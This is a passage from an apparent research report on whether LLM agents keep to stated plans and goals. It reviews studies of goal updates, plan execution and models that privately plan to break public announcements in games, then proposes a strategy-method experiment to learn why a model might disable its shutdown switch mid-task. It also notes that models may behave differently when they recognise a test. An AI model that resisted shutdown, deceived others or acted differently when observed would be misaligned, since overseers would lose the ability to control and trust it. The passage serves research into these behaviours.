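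In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal in the model's instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. Their behavior resembles that of the resolute agent that allows a goal update and then ignores it. But the experimenters changed the original text without announcing it, so the models may not have noticed. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts usually switched to the new goal.

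If pattern-copying explains these results, an agent can depart from its plan without re-planning in this report's sense, because it hasn't compared the continuations and come to prefer a new one. Pattern-copying can also keep an agent on a plan it should drop.

### Stated plans and later choices

Other experiments compare what a model says it will do with what it then does. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then work through the task one action at a time with the plan in view. The models carried out the planned steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. For Qwen3.6 on web tasks, the share fell from 66% for the shortest plans to 5% for plans of more than ten steps. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs by programming agents and found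 that periodic reminders of the plan can reduce violations.

Departures like these can be consistent. A list of steps doesn't cover unexpected events, so an agent that finds a file missing may be right to do something else.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, came closer to asking about a contingency. They asked three models how they would handle pressure to break company rules, then put the models under that pressure. All three had committed strongly to following the rules, but under pressure some followed them significantly more often than others. But the question was general, so a model could have meant its answer and still judged a particular case to be an exception.

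An agent that breaks a commitment may also have planned to do so from the start. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play repeated games in which each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had already written the deviation into their private plans more than 90% of the time. But in a game where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements. An observer who saw only announcements and actions couldn't tell planned deviations from unplanned ones. Even the unplanned deviations may not be changes of preference, because each model saw the others' announcements before it acted.

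The most direct comparison between choosing once and choosing repeatedly comes from a gambling experiment. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, play a slot machine that loses 10% of each stake on average. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round under the same limit.

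The fixed stake works like a commitment device. But Lee and colleagues didn't prompt the model beforehand for the stake it would choose after each possible result. If its answer would have been to stake more after a loss, the 85% comes from carrying out a bad policy rather than abandoning a good one.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

If a language model running the database job disabled its off switch at step 50, we couldn't tell why from these studies. It might have re-planned, found its instructions ambiguous, carried on with the task out of habit, or intended to resist from the start. The studies didn't measure what the model would choose in each contingency before it was told about the shutdown.

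Experimental economists do this with the strategy method, in which people decide in advance what they will do at every point where they might have to choose. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) contrasts it with letting people choose as the game unfolds, which does not show what they would have done at points the game never reached. The paper also cites a survey of 29 experimental studies that used both procedures.

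Language models suit the method well because experimenters can start many identical copies. At step 0, the experimenters would show some copies each log that might appear at step 50 and have them choose, for each log, whether to leave the switch alone. Software would then carry out the recorded choice. Other copies would get no question in advance and would choose freely after reading the log. Because the first group's choices are binding, the experiment doesn't rely on the copies to predict their own behaviour. This matters because *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) finds no reason to assume that language models learn to make such predictions reliably for hypothetical situations.

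Two further groups would also choose freely at step 50. One would have instructions stating that shutdown takes priority over the job. The other would learn from the log that nobody needs the job any more. In pure cases, the choices after a shutdown note would be:

| Reason for resisting | Choice at step 0 | Choice at step 50 | Step 50, priority stated | Step 50, job cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
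| Intended to from the start, to finish the job | Disable | Disable | Disable | Leave alone |
| Re-planned to finish the job | Leave alone | Disable | Disable | Leave alone |
| Ambiguous instructions | Mixed | Mixed | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Habit of completing tasks | Leave alone | Disable | Disable | Disable |

ShutdownMod already contains a hint about the last column. In all three collections, the models disobeyed least often when told in the request that the task had been cancelled, which we wouldn't expect if they were acting purely from habit. If a habit comes from the record of earlier steps, replacing that record with a short summary should also weaken it.

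The same set-up could show whether an agent is resolute, naive or sophisticated. Suppose copies that were not asked a question at step 0 disable the switch. Other copies can see the answer they gave at step 0, but no software forces them to follow it. If they leave the switch alone, they are behaving resolutely. Experimenters could ask another group at step 0 to predict what they will do. A naive agent would wrongly predict that it will leave the switch alone, while a sophisticated one would predict that it will disable the switch.

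The experiment would need more than 1,000 runs. At GPT-5.6-Sol's failure rate of 0.3% on Terminal-Bench, 1,000 runs would produce about three failures, too few to compare the groups. Using recordings of real work would also help, since models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had outside models estimate the probability that each transcript was a test. The estimates averaged 79% for the developer sessions, compared with 95% and 98% for the two benchmarks.
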